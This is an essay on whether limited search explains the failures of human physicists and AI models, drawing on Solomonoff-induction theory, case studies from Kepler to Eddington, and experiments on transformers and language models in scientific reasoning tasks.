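Wan and Mei's construction relies on compression. A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it into few bits, because arithmetic coding needs only about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a word to which the model gave probability $p$. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. A program that contains the model, the compressed text and a random seed can print the text and then continue it. Wan and Mei add up the weights of all such programs, one for each seed. This total can't exceed the universal prior, which includes every program, and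 the total rises as the model gets better at predicting the text.

This gives a lower bound on the universal prior, but only with a convenient choice of universal computer. Wan and Mei build the model into the computer, so its size doesn't count towards the length of the programs. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters takes up 112 billion bits, and counting them would shrink every program's weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 112 billion.

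The definition of Solomonoff induction allows any universal computer, so the choice of computer is legitimate, but it means the result shows little about language models in particular. Laplace's rule also gives probabilities, so one could build it into a universal computer and prove a similar bound. Sterkenburg makes the general point that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some universal computer.

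The claim about predictions needs a further assumption. Wan and Mei show that programs built from the model predict roughly what the model predicts, apart from a common factor that disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. To extend this result to the ideal, which also includes all the other programs, they assume a "sufficiently trained" model, without saying how much training is sufficient. A lower bound on the universal prior can't replace this assumption, because a prediction is a ratio of two totals, and the ratio can rise or fall even while both totals rise.

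Wan and Mei also tested advice they drew from the theory, that the worked examples in a prompt should be ones on which the model gives the right answer a low probability. Choosing these examples instead of ones on which the model was confident improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of four models and three tasks, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The advice may be good, but it would also follow from any theory on which learners gain more from their mistakes.

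*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor can come close to the lowest possible loss, averaged over everything it might encounter, and still do badly in unusual cases. Suppose its total loss is allowed to exceed the ideal by 0.01 bits on average, and some opening stretch of data occurs with a probability of one in a million. The predictor could match the ideal everywhere else and treat the 10,000 bits after this opening as coin flips. Each of those guesses adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening is so rare that the average rises by at most 0.01 bits. For a source that always begins this way, however, the predictor is useless for those 10,000 bits.

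The same margin also allows confident mistakes. After the rare opening, the predictor could give the correct bit a probability of only 1 per cent about 1,500 times in a row. Li and Teng prove that, in the worst case, the extra error grows in proportion to the margin divided by the source's weight, while the extra error averaged over all sources stays about as small as the margin. A predictor can therefore have an excellent average score and still predict rare sources very poorly. Li and Teng construct such predictors deliberately for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that training produces them.

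For a language model, what counts as rare depends largely on what people have written. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage, because human text fits the tasks people want done far better than the output of random programs does. But a theory nobody has thought of appears nowhere in the text, and low average loss does little to ensure that the model will consider it. So a model could overlook the same theories people do, even if nobody gave it a physicist's rules.

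Li and Teng argue that training on extra data from neglected kinds of sources would help, and that random programs could supply some of it. Random programs can produce patterns that nobody has thought of, but a long program of any particular kind will almost never turn up by chance.

### When every bias counts as a heuristic

Premise 2 is true if "heuristic" describes any system with an inductive bias, since Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor has one. Context tree weighting misses every pattern that requires a longer memory than it has, and networks miss whatever their training didn't prepare them for. But a word this broad doesn't help us work out what any particular predictor will miss. Laplace's rule has an inductive bias too, and nobody expects it to repeat the mistakes of nineteenth-century physicists.

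Sterkenburg discusses experiments in which Mingard and colleagues set a neural network's parameters at random and found that it computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. He finds the result interesting but warns against treating it as evidence that networks share Solomonoff's universal preference for simplicity, because in his view every predictor favours hypotheses that are simple by some measure.

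In a narrower sense, a heuristic searcher proposes candidates, tests them, and uses rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Physicists and equation-finding programs do this, but context tree weighting doesn't, so in this sense premise 2 isn't true of all feasible learners. Supporters of the premise can fairly reply that context tree weighting is far too limited to do physics. A superintelligent theorist would have to consider long hypotheses, and nobody knows a practical way to cover all of those.

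Trained networks are harder to classify. Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps, most of which slightly improve its predictions. This is a kind of selective search, and like human science it depends on intermediate results that look like progress. But these are settings of millions or billions of numbers, and no physicist chooses between them by taste. A trained language model can also reason by writing out intermediate steps. If it proposes a law, checks it against data and revises it, it is doing a heuristic search in the narrow sense, using rules it learned largely from human writing.

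Premise 2 may therefore be true, even in the narrow sense, of the systems that matter most, but that wouldn't make their errors resemble ours. A physicist who understands a pattern still understands it when it continues for four times longer than usual. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024, while an older type of network did much better.

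Premise 4 depends on specific rules that machines and physicists share. For example, a program that looks for conserved quantities could go wrong on a pendulum that loses energy to friction if nobody has measured the heat, and a physicist who trusted the same rule could make the same mistake. Researchers can read an equation-finding program's rules in its code and predict such failures. Nobody has written down the rules that a language model follows when it proposes a theory, so researchers have to test the model to find out which human habits it has acquired.

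## Why past physical theories failed, and which failures came from limited search

Premise 3 of the argument from boundedness is that human theories failed because human search was selective. Psychologists have good evidence that people consider only a few of the hypotheses open to them and that this causes errors. It is harder to show that selective search caused the well-known failures of physics.

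### People as approximate reasoners

Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, modelled how a child might work out a theory of magnets. The child has ten similar-looking objects. Three are magnets, five are pieces of metal that magnets attract, and two do nothing. An ideal learner would weigh every possible theory against the evidence, but the program that Ullman and colleagues wrote holds only one theory at a time. It repeats three steps:

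1. It changes a random part of its theory, for example by adding a law or a new category of object.
2. It works out which objects fit best into which category.
3. It keeps the new theory if it does better on fit and simplicity combined, and occasionally even if it does worse.

As time passes, the program accepts fewer changes for the worse. It therefore tries out many theories early on and later settles down.

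The program had a complete list of which objects interact. In 50 of 70 runs it reached the right theory within 1,600 rounds, and in the other 20 it had only a partial theory. In a second test, the program had to learn how categories pass on their properties (birds have wings, so a canary has wings), and it succeeded in 52 of 60 runs. Within each test, every run used the same data, and the data were sufficient, so all 28 failures came from the search.

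A common intermediate theory groups the magnets with the other magnetic metal objects and predicts that everything in the group interacts. It predicts 28 interacting pairs among the ten objects, but only 18 pairs interact. In the other ten, neither object is a magnet, so the two don't attract each other. Most small changes to this theory make it worse, so a learner can keep it for a long time despite having all the information needed to fix the theory.

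These are simulations, and the comparison with children is loose. Ullman and colleagues point to similar plateaus, sudden jumps and wrong turns in both. They also gave the program templates for useful kinds of law. Without these, it would mostly have searched through useless ones.

In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) named one object in a scene, such as a table, and asked 59 participants how likely it was that the scene also contained an object beginning with C. Some versions of the question gave typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object"), and some gave odd ones, such as a cannon, a cow or a canoe. The correct answer is the same for all versions, but typical examples raised people's estimates and odd ones lowered them.

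Dasgupta and colleagues explain this with a random search much like the one in the magnet program. In their model, people move from one possible object to another, starting with whatever the question mentions. A person who starts with a chair tends to stay there because a chair is likely. Almost anything is more likely than a cannon, so a person who starts with a cannon soon moves on, often to objects that don't begin with C. With unlimited steps, the starting point would stop mattering. The model fitted the answers best with 230 steps when people had 20 seconds, with 170 when they had five, and with 110 when they also had to remember three digits.

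The support is only partial. Typical examples had a stronger effect on quick answers than on slow ones, but the effect of odd examples did not clearly differ, and the memory task showed the opposite pattern. In another experiment, with 180 people, typical examples made no clear difference. Making a 20-second guess about furniture is also very different from developing a theory of gravity, which many people work on for years.

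Dasgupta and colleagues compared their model with another that draws each hypothesis independently instead of moving from one to the next. Both approach the ideal answer as the number of hypotheses grows. With only a few hypotheses, however, odd examples would not lower the second model's estimates. This matters for premise 4 because it means that even errors that come purely from considering too few hypotheses depend on how the reasoner searches.

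### Theories nobody had thought of

Dasgupta and colleagues open with Johannes Kepler, who struggled for years to describe the orbit of Mars with circles before he settled on an ellipse. They think he was slow because he had failed to come up with the ellipse, not because he had compared the two and preferred circles. This is doubtful, because Kepler had already thought of the ellipse but hadn't taken it seriously. In a 1603 letter, about two years before he adopted the ellipse, he told the astronomer David Fabricius that the problem would be easy if the orbit were elliptical. He also used ellipses as a calculating aid while he still believed that the orbit was egg-shaped.

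The philosopher Kyle Stanford generalizes from such cases in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often reach a theory by ruling out every rival they know of and believing the one that is left. This works only if the true theory was among those they considered. An unconceived alternative is a hypothesis that fits the evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody has yet thought of. Stanford argues from history that accepted theories usually have such alternatives, and that today's theories probably do too.

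Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity, as Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Charles Darwin thought that a parent's features directly produce the child's, and did not consider that both might come from shared hereditary material. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others. August Weismann never imagined that specialised cells could each contain a full copy of the hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all three of the missed ideas, so these were serious possibilities rather than philosophers' inventions. Stanford suggests that the failures to consider them may come from a general feature of human cognition, a claim close to premise 3.

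But his definition limits what these cases can show. If the alternative only fitted the evidence as well as Darwin's theory did, thinking of it would not have told Darwin which was right. An unlimited reasoner with Darwin's evidence would have divided its probability between the two theories, mostly according to their length. Limited search therefore explains Darwin's overconfidence, but it explains his choice of theory only if the evidence already favoured the alternative.

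The philosophers Forber and Godfrey-Smith objected that Stanford had shown the limits of three men, not of science, since the scientific community was small at the time and found the missing ideas fairly soon. Stanford answered that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no clear boundary, so however many scientists think of, others may remain. Ruhmkorff replies that the cases don't support this, because people's failure to notice alternatives in the past doesn't mean there are always more to notice.

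Ruhmkorff also thinks the sample is biased, because Stanford looked only at theories that scientists later discarded. If scientists are good at ranking the theories they know but bad at thinking of new ones, nearly every discarded theory will have been replaced by a new one, whether or not today's theories have unconceived rivals. The same problem affects premise 3, because a list of only failures cannot show how often selective search leads to failure.

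Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, accepts nearly everything Stanford says about history. He thinks it would be foolish to deny that scientists miss alternatives, but argues that parts of their theories survive anyway. Physicists have held very different views of the electron, yet they all believed in negative charge, which they could manipulate in experiments. He calls Stanford's problem "something of a novel red herring", because realists already needed this reply to an older argument, that today's theories are probably false because most past ones were. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, disagrees, because Stanford's version also offers an explanation of why science falls short. Premise 3 needs such an explanation, and whether Stanford's is the right one has to be settled case by case.

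### Five causes and one test

A physical theory can fail for at least five reasons:

- There were too few data to favour a better theory.
- Nobody considered the right hypothesis.
- The consequences of a theory were too hard to compute.
- The theorist had a mistaken sense of what is simple.
- The theorist refused to test the theory or to give it up.

Of these, only missed hypotheses and infeasible calculations support premise 3. The Moon's orbit provides a clear example of trouble with calculation. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, and he proposed adding a term to the law. Eighteen months later, with the same data and Newton's original law, he had carried the calculation further and found that the quantities he had neglected made up the missing half.

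If an unlimited Solomonoff reasoner with the same data would also have made an error, the error came from the data. If not, we can ask whether someone with the theorist's education, tastes and loyalties who thought a million times faster would have avoided it. If this person would have, the error came from limited search or calculation, and otherwise it came from habit. Clairaut's error came from limited calculation, because an unlimited reasoner would have known what Newton's law implies for the Moon, and a faster Clairaut would have finished his calculation in under a minute.

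Nobody can run the ideal reasoner, so the answers rest on rough estimates of whether a theory shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state the theory. They also rest on judgement about what Kepler would have done if he could have worked faster.

### Kepler's nested solids

In 1596 Kepler published an explanation of why there were six planets and why they were at their distances from the Sun. There are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, and six planets have five gaps between them. Kepler imagined a sphere for each planet and placed one solid in each gap, so that it fitted inside the outer planet's sphere and around the inner planet's sphere. Each sphere was a shell thick enough to contain the planet's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun.

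Each solid then gives a predicted ratio of the inner planet's farthest distance to the outer planet's nearest distance. The table compares these ratios with those from modern orbits.

| Gap | Solid | Fraction from the solid | Fraction from modern orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | Cube | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Jupiter to Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Mars to Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.79 | 0.74 |
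| Earth to Venus | Icosahedron | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Venus to Mercury | Octahedron | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The match is closer than chance would usually produce. If the five fractions were random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them would come this close to a given set of values would be about one in 16,000. Kepler could choose the order of the solids, which gives 30 different sets of values, so the chance that at least one set would fit this closely is about one in 500.

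But odds of 500 to 1 are worth only nine bits, roughly one character of text. Explaining why there are six planets saves perhaps three more. A program that defines the regular solids and fits spheres around them needs far more than 12 bits, so the ideal reasoner would have avoided Kepler's error by giving more weight to programs that simply list the distances.

Even if Kepler could have searched faster, he probably would still have thought that the Platonic solids set the distances between the planets. He believed that God had built the heavens on geometry, and he defended the solids in a new edition of his book in 1621, long after he had far better data from the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Historians disagree about whether theology or a mathematician's taste did more to attract him to the scheme, but either would have given him a mistaken sense of what is simple. A wider search would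 not have found the right law either, because astronomers now think that there isn't one and that the distances depend on how the planets happened to form.

The same book contains a better case for premise 3. Kepler also wanted a rule linking a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Mercury takes 88 days to go round the Sun and Venus takes 225. He added half the difference to the shorter period to get 156.5, and concluded that Venus was 156.5/88, or 1.78, times as far away as Mercury. By Copernicus's figures it was 1.91 times as far. The correct law, under which the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, gives 1.87. It fits Copernicus's figures better than Kepler's rule does for four of the five pairs of neighbouring planets.

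Kepler found his third law in 1618, although he already had usable data in 1596. The formula is so short that a complete search of simple formulas would find it almost immediately. His tastes didn't stand in the way, since he was delighted with the law when he found it. If he had been able to test formulas faster, he would probably have found it in 1596.

### Descartes' collision rules

René Descartes published seven rules for collisions between perfectly hard bodies in 1644. In his system, a collision preserves the total of size times speed, whatever the direction of motion. Under one rule, a body moving at speed 4 that hits an equal body at rest bounces back at speed 3 and sends the other off at speed 1. In reality, when a hard, springy ball hits an equal ball at rest head-on, the first almost stops and the second moves off at nearly the first's original speed. Under another rule, a small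 body can never move a larger one at rest, however fast it arrives.

The rules also contradict each other if motion is relative. Descartes correctly held that two equal hard bodies that collide head-on, each moving at speed 2, bounce back at speed 2. To an observer on a boat that travels alongside one of them before the collision and keeps its velocity, that body is at first at rest and the other approaches at speed 4. After the collision, the body that was moving appears to be at rest, and the other moves away at speed 4. Descartes' rule for this situation gives speeds of 3 and 1. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens used the boat argument in the 1650s to work out the correct rules, which he published in 1669.

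An unlimited reasoner that had watched ordinary objects collide would have dropped Descartes' rules quickly. Descartes knew that the rules seemed to conflict with experience, but he replied that they applied to bodies isolated from everything around them, whereas real bodies move through air and other fluids. In the French edition of 1647 he added that he would trust his reasoning over his senses. Faster reasoning would not have helped someone with that attitude, and the boat argument takes only a few lines.

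Historians disagree about why Descartes got the rules of collision wrong. Some blame his neglect of experiment. Others think he derived the rules from metaphysical principles about how bodies resist change, and never meant them as predictions about visible objects. He may also never have considered a conserved quantity that depends on direction. If so, limited search was part of the cause, since Huygens reached the right rules from the same kind of evidence.

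### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the calculated position.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, whose elliptical orbit slowly rotates. In 1859 he reported that the known planets could not account for 38 arcseconds of this rotation per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon told him he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun that March, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit of just under 20 days for the new planet. The planet, which became known as Vulcan, does not exist. General relativity accounted for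 the rotation in 1915.

Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from Mercury's orbit in 1859, just as he had from Uranus's. The earlier inference had led to the discovery of Neptune, and astronomers had discovered more than 50 asteroids since 1801, so small unseen bodies were plainly common. The evidence against Newton's law was a single number, about 38 arcseconds per century, which takes five or six bits to encode. Saving so few bits could not have justified a much longer law of gravity. Le Verrier's inference was reasonable but failed for lack of data, and the ideal reasoner would probably have given unseen matter a high probability too.

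The answer changes as the data grow. Vulcan should have crossed the Sun several times a year unless its orbit was steeply tilted, and astronomers who looked for it could not confirm that it existed. Le Verrier still believed in it when he died in 1877, which looks more like attachment than lack of data. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that gravity would produce the extra rotation of Mercury's orbit if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Ernest Brown's work on the Moon ruled out this change to the law in 1903, and eclipse photographs up to 1908 showed no planet of the necessary size.

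After 1905, physicists had both the Mercury observations and special relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time, along with the experiments behind it. An unlimited reasoner might have had enough evidence to favour general relativity. Einstein took from 1907 to 1915 to find it, and a faster theorist would presumably have needed less time. The failure to explain Mercury's orbit may therefore have been due at first to a lack of data and later to limited search. Some historians think astronomers kept Newton's law in the meantime out of loyalty to Newton, while others think they were right to try every kind of hidden matter before changing a law that worked almost everywhere else.

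### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the Earth's age from how quickly it loses heat. He assumed that it began as hot rock at the same temperature throughout and had cooled by conduction ever since. The cooled layer gets thicker over time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth. If the starting temperature is $T$, the present rise per foot is $G$ and $\kappa$ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, the age is

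$$t=\frac{T^2}{\pi\,\kappa\,G^2}$$

Kelvin used 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit for $T$, one degree per 50 feet for $G$, and 400 square feet per year for $\kappa$. The formula then gives about 97 million years. He published 98 million, with a range of 20 to 400 million to allow for uncertainty in the figures. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times his upper limit.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the weak point in 1895. In Kelvin's model, only the outer couple of hundred kilometres have cooled. If heat moves more easily in the deep interior, for example because the rock there slowly flows, the interior keeps warming the layer near the surface. The steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface can then last much longer. Perry showed that the same measurements allowed an age of two or three billion years.

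The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued in 2007 that Kelvin's real mistake was the one Perry found. Textbooks often say instead that Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity, whose heat physicists first measured in 1903. That would make his error a case of too little data. But the geophysicists argued that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model hardly changes the answer, because only heat from the outer layer has time to escape.

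If they are right, the ideal reasoner would not have known the Earth's age in 1862 either, but its estimate would have covered billions of years as well as millions, since the data didn't show how heat moves deep inside the Earth. Kelvin's error was to rule out billions of years. More thinking time might have led him to Perry's idea, but he resisted it partly because the tides had convinced him that the Earth was as rigid as steel. Perry had to point out that a rigid solid can still flow over long periods. So limited search may explain part of the failure up to 1895.

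Limited search can't explain why Kelvin narrowed his range for the Earth's age to between 20 and 40 million years in 1897, because Perry had already sent him his calculations. Kelvin also argued separately that the Sun could not have shone for much longer if its heat came from gravitational contraction. No physicist then knew of nuclear fusion, so that part of his confidence came from missing data.

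### Eddington's 136 and 137

The fine-structure constant measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It has no units, and its inverse is close to 137. In 1929 the British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington claimed to have derived from pure theory that the inverse was exactly 136. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron uses four-by-four tables of numbers, which have 16 entries. Eddington argued that a pair of electrons needs a 16-by-16 table. If the table is symmetric, so that the entries above the diagonal repeat those below it, it contains $16\times17/2=136$ independent numbers.

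Eddington's theory predicted an inverse fine-structure constant of exactly 136. When measurements favoured 137, he soon found a theoretical reason to add 1. He worked on the theory until he died in 1944. The modern value is about 137.036, and the measurement uncertainty is far too small for the true value to be a whole number.

A program can store the number 137 in eight bits, so even a perfect derivation would have saved only about eight bits, plus a few for the decimal places measured at the time. Eddington's derivation takes many more bits than that to state, so the ideal reasoner would have preferred to store the number.

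Eddington would have been more likely to go wrong if he had searched faster. The number 137 is also $2^7+3^2$ and $11^2+4^2$, and the number of such formulas grows quickly with their length. Someone who tries more of them without penalizing longer formulas will find more coincidences and have more chances to invent a justification for one. Some historians dismiss Eddington's derivation as numerology. Others take seriously his view that the constants of physics reflect the way people measure the world, and so can be worked out without experiments. In neither account did he fail because he searched too little.

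### How many of the failures limited search explains

Limited search fully explains none of the five main cases. It may partly explain three: Descartes' rules on one reading, the later years of the Mercury problem, and Kelvin's estimate before 1895. The two clear examples of failure from limited search are Kepler's rule for the planets' periods and Clairaut's calculation of the Moon's orbit, and each man later corrected his own error. Premise 3 is therefore true of some failures but not of failures in general.

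These cases can't show what share of failures came from limited search. People remember errors that a famous scientist defended for decades, so a list of well-known failures probably overrepresents stubbornness. Errors corrected within a few years are easy to forget, and limited search may have caused a larger share of those.

| Failure | Would an unlimited reasoner have erred? | Would a faster human have erred? | Main cause | Due to limited search? |
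|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's solids, 1596 | No | Probably | Mistaken sense of what is simple | No |
| Kepler's rule for periods, 1596 | Probably not | Probably not | Right hypothesis not considered | Yes |
| Descartes' collision rules, 1644 | No | Probably | Refusal to test | Partly, on one reading |
| Clairaut's doubt about Newton's law, 1747 | No | No | Consequences too hard to compute | Yes |
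| Vulcan, 1859 | Probably | Yes, with the same data | Too little data | No |
| Mercury's orbit, about 1905 to 1915 | Perhaps not | Probably not | Right hypothesis not considered | Probably |
| Kelvin's age of the Earth, 1862 to 1895 | No, it would have been less certain | Perhaps not | Right hypothesis not considered | Partly |
| Kelvin's age of the Earth, after 1895 | No, it would have been less certain | Yes | Refusal to give up a theory, and too little data about the Sun | No |
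| Eddington's 136 and 137, from 1929 | No | Yes | Mistaken sense of what is simple | No |

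## Whether AI systems make the errors human theorists made

A machine might make a human theorist's errors because it has too little computing power to do better, or because it learned them from human writing. Learned errors don't support the argument from boundedness, which concerns limited computation, because a machine with the same computing power but different training data might not make them.

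If a language model makes an error that human theorists made, the cause could be its limited computation or the human text it learned from. A network that has never seen text is a better test, because it can't have learned the error from human writing.

### Networks that learned only from orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained such a network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Each sequence gave the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The network learned to predict the next position, and on solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

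Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system. If the network already represented masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. But its predictions at the other points were poor.

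In a larger test, they trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to find the formula that best matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance altogether. Symbolic regression did recover Newton's law from the answers of a simple learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

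The failure doesn't resemble anything in the history of physics, where nobody has proposed that gravity depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. It might still count as a failure that comes from being bounded, because the network had plenty of data and no human habits to inherit. But the formulas summarise the network's predictions on a task for which it had little training, and aren't theories it had learned.

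The original training rewarded only correct predictions of the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When they trained a network further to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict the next move. Similarly, one can predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, as Kepler did, without knowing about forces.

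*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin an arbitrary code. The network had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random errors to the training inputs, so that the network learned to recover from its own small mistakes.

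After these changes the network learned ellipses, but it still had no precise representation of force. Whether it formed one depended on how many past positions it was given. Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could recover various quantities, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Positions the network sees | Score for the ellipse | Score for the force |
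|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is 1, and be observed every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it inwards by $1\times0.2^2$, or 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true orbit to three decimal places.

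The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by an error in any one of them. The tighter memory limit led to a deeper theory but worse predictions, so it is hard to say in general how limited resources will affect a learner. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. Someone who didn't know Newton's law would probably have kept the network that predicted better.

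The experiment used idealised orbits around a single fixed sun, and reading quantities off the network can only find those that researchers thought to look for. Vafa and colleagues had avoided this technique because it can often find quantities that the network doesn't use, so it is unclear whether the network with two positions would pass their test.

### Tests that can only agree

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason published a test of it in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and keeps the wrong guess. Testing 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, which would show that the guess is wrong because 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit it.

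Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right with their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually. Those six had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar game to eight language models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Each model had 45 turns to guess a hidden rule and test new triples. Qwen3-8B, a small model, found the rule in 6 per cent of games when it answered without written reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73 per cent. Models that tested against their own guesses more often tended to find the rule more often.

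Jhaveri and colleagues ran the three Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, a rough test of whether the bias comes from too little computation.

| Model | Written reasoning | Tokens per turn | Games solved | Contradicting tests per agreeing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 8 | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 1,088 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 8 | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 1,179 | 34% | 0.19 |
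| Qwen3-32B | no | 7 | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 1,030 | 41% | 0.14 |

When they wrote more than a hundred times as much, all three models solved more games but also became more inclined to run tests that agreed with their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues reduced this bias with a short instruction to take one property of the last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. Qwen3-32B with reasoning then solved 61 per cent of games, up from 41, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.54. Across the six models that reasoned in writing, this instruction and another borrowed from psychology raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent.

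The bias looks more like a habit than a result of limited computation, since testing 1, 2, 3 takes no more work than testing 8, 10, 12. The habit is sometimes sensible. If the hidden rule were "even numbers going up by two, all below 10", testing 8, 10, 12 would expose the wrong guess. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which tests that fit the guess are least useful.

The models may have learned the habit from people, who describe their reasoning in the text that models train on. Or any learner might develop it after training on problems where tests that agree with the hypothesis usually work. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because all the models were trained on human text. An experiment on a network that learned to choose its own tests without any text could separate them.

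### Theories by 73 social scientists and 25 language models

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) directly compared human and machine theorists. The humans were 13 professors and 60 doctoral students, and 17 of the 73 had published on racial or gender inequality. The machines were 25 widely used language models, each run in a separate conversation.

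The task was to predict which academic papers discuss racial inequality and which discuss gender inequality. Li and colleagues listed 13 features of a paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors and whether it appeared in a social science journal. Contributors chose the five features they expected to predict the topic best and predicted the direction of each effect. They also chose three of the 78 possible interactions between pairs of features. They wrote a theory to explain their choices and drew a causal diagram. After seeing the results, they could revise the theory.

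The actual results came from statistical models fitted to about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. For single features, a contributor gains a point for each of the top five features chosen with the right direction and loses a point for each one chosen with the wrong direction. The score is the total divided by five, so 0.4 is equivalent to two correct choices out of five. Random choices would average zero. The score for pairs works the same way with three choices.

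| Task | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models matched people on single features for race and did slightly better for gender. On pairs, they scored three times as high as people for race, while both groups did no better than chance for gender. Pooling everyone's choices by averaging them helped people more than it helped the models. After pooling, people scored statistically significantly higher on single features for race, but the other differences were not significant.

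People and models also made some of the same mistakes. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether the paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 contributors correctly chose it. The share of Asian authors was one of the best predictors of whether a paper discussed gender, but only six contributors chose it, so at least 19 of the 25 models and 67 of the 73 people missed it. Most contributors seem to have assumed that racial features predict papers about race and that gender predicts papers about gender. Everyone who chose the pair of female authorship and social science journals as a predictor for gender also got its direction wrong.

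Machines and people clearly shared a blind spot here, but limited search didn't cause it. There are 1,287 ways to choose five features out of 13 and 32 ways to assign their directions, so there are only 41,184 possible answers, which a laptop could list instantly. The contributors had no data to choose between the answers, so they relied on what they expected to be true. The models presumably got their expectations from the writings of people much like their human competitors. Li and colleagues treat these error patterns as exploratory findings.

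The models' theories were more elaborate than people's. Before seeing the results, a typical model drew about seven causal paths and five unobserved variables, while a typical person drew five paths and two unobserved variables. The model's written explanation was also more than twice as long. Expert raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories. But within each group, those with more elaborate theories did not make more accurate predictions. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs, so a preference for elaborate theories is roughly the opposite, and it may be a weakness of the raters as much as of the models.

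Li and colleagues also measured how much the meaning of each explanation changed after its author saw the results, and found that the models' explanations changed 42 per cent more than people's on average. People revised more when their predictions had been worse, but the models showed no such pattern. They suggest that a model may be writing a new answer to a longer prompt rather than revising a belief. Such a model would avoid Kelvin's stubbornness, but it might also drop a good theory as readily as a bad one.

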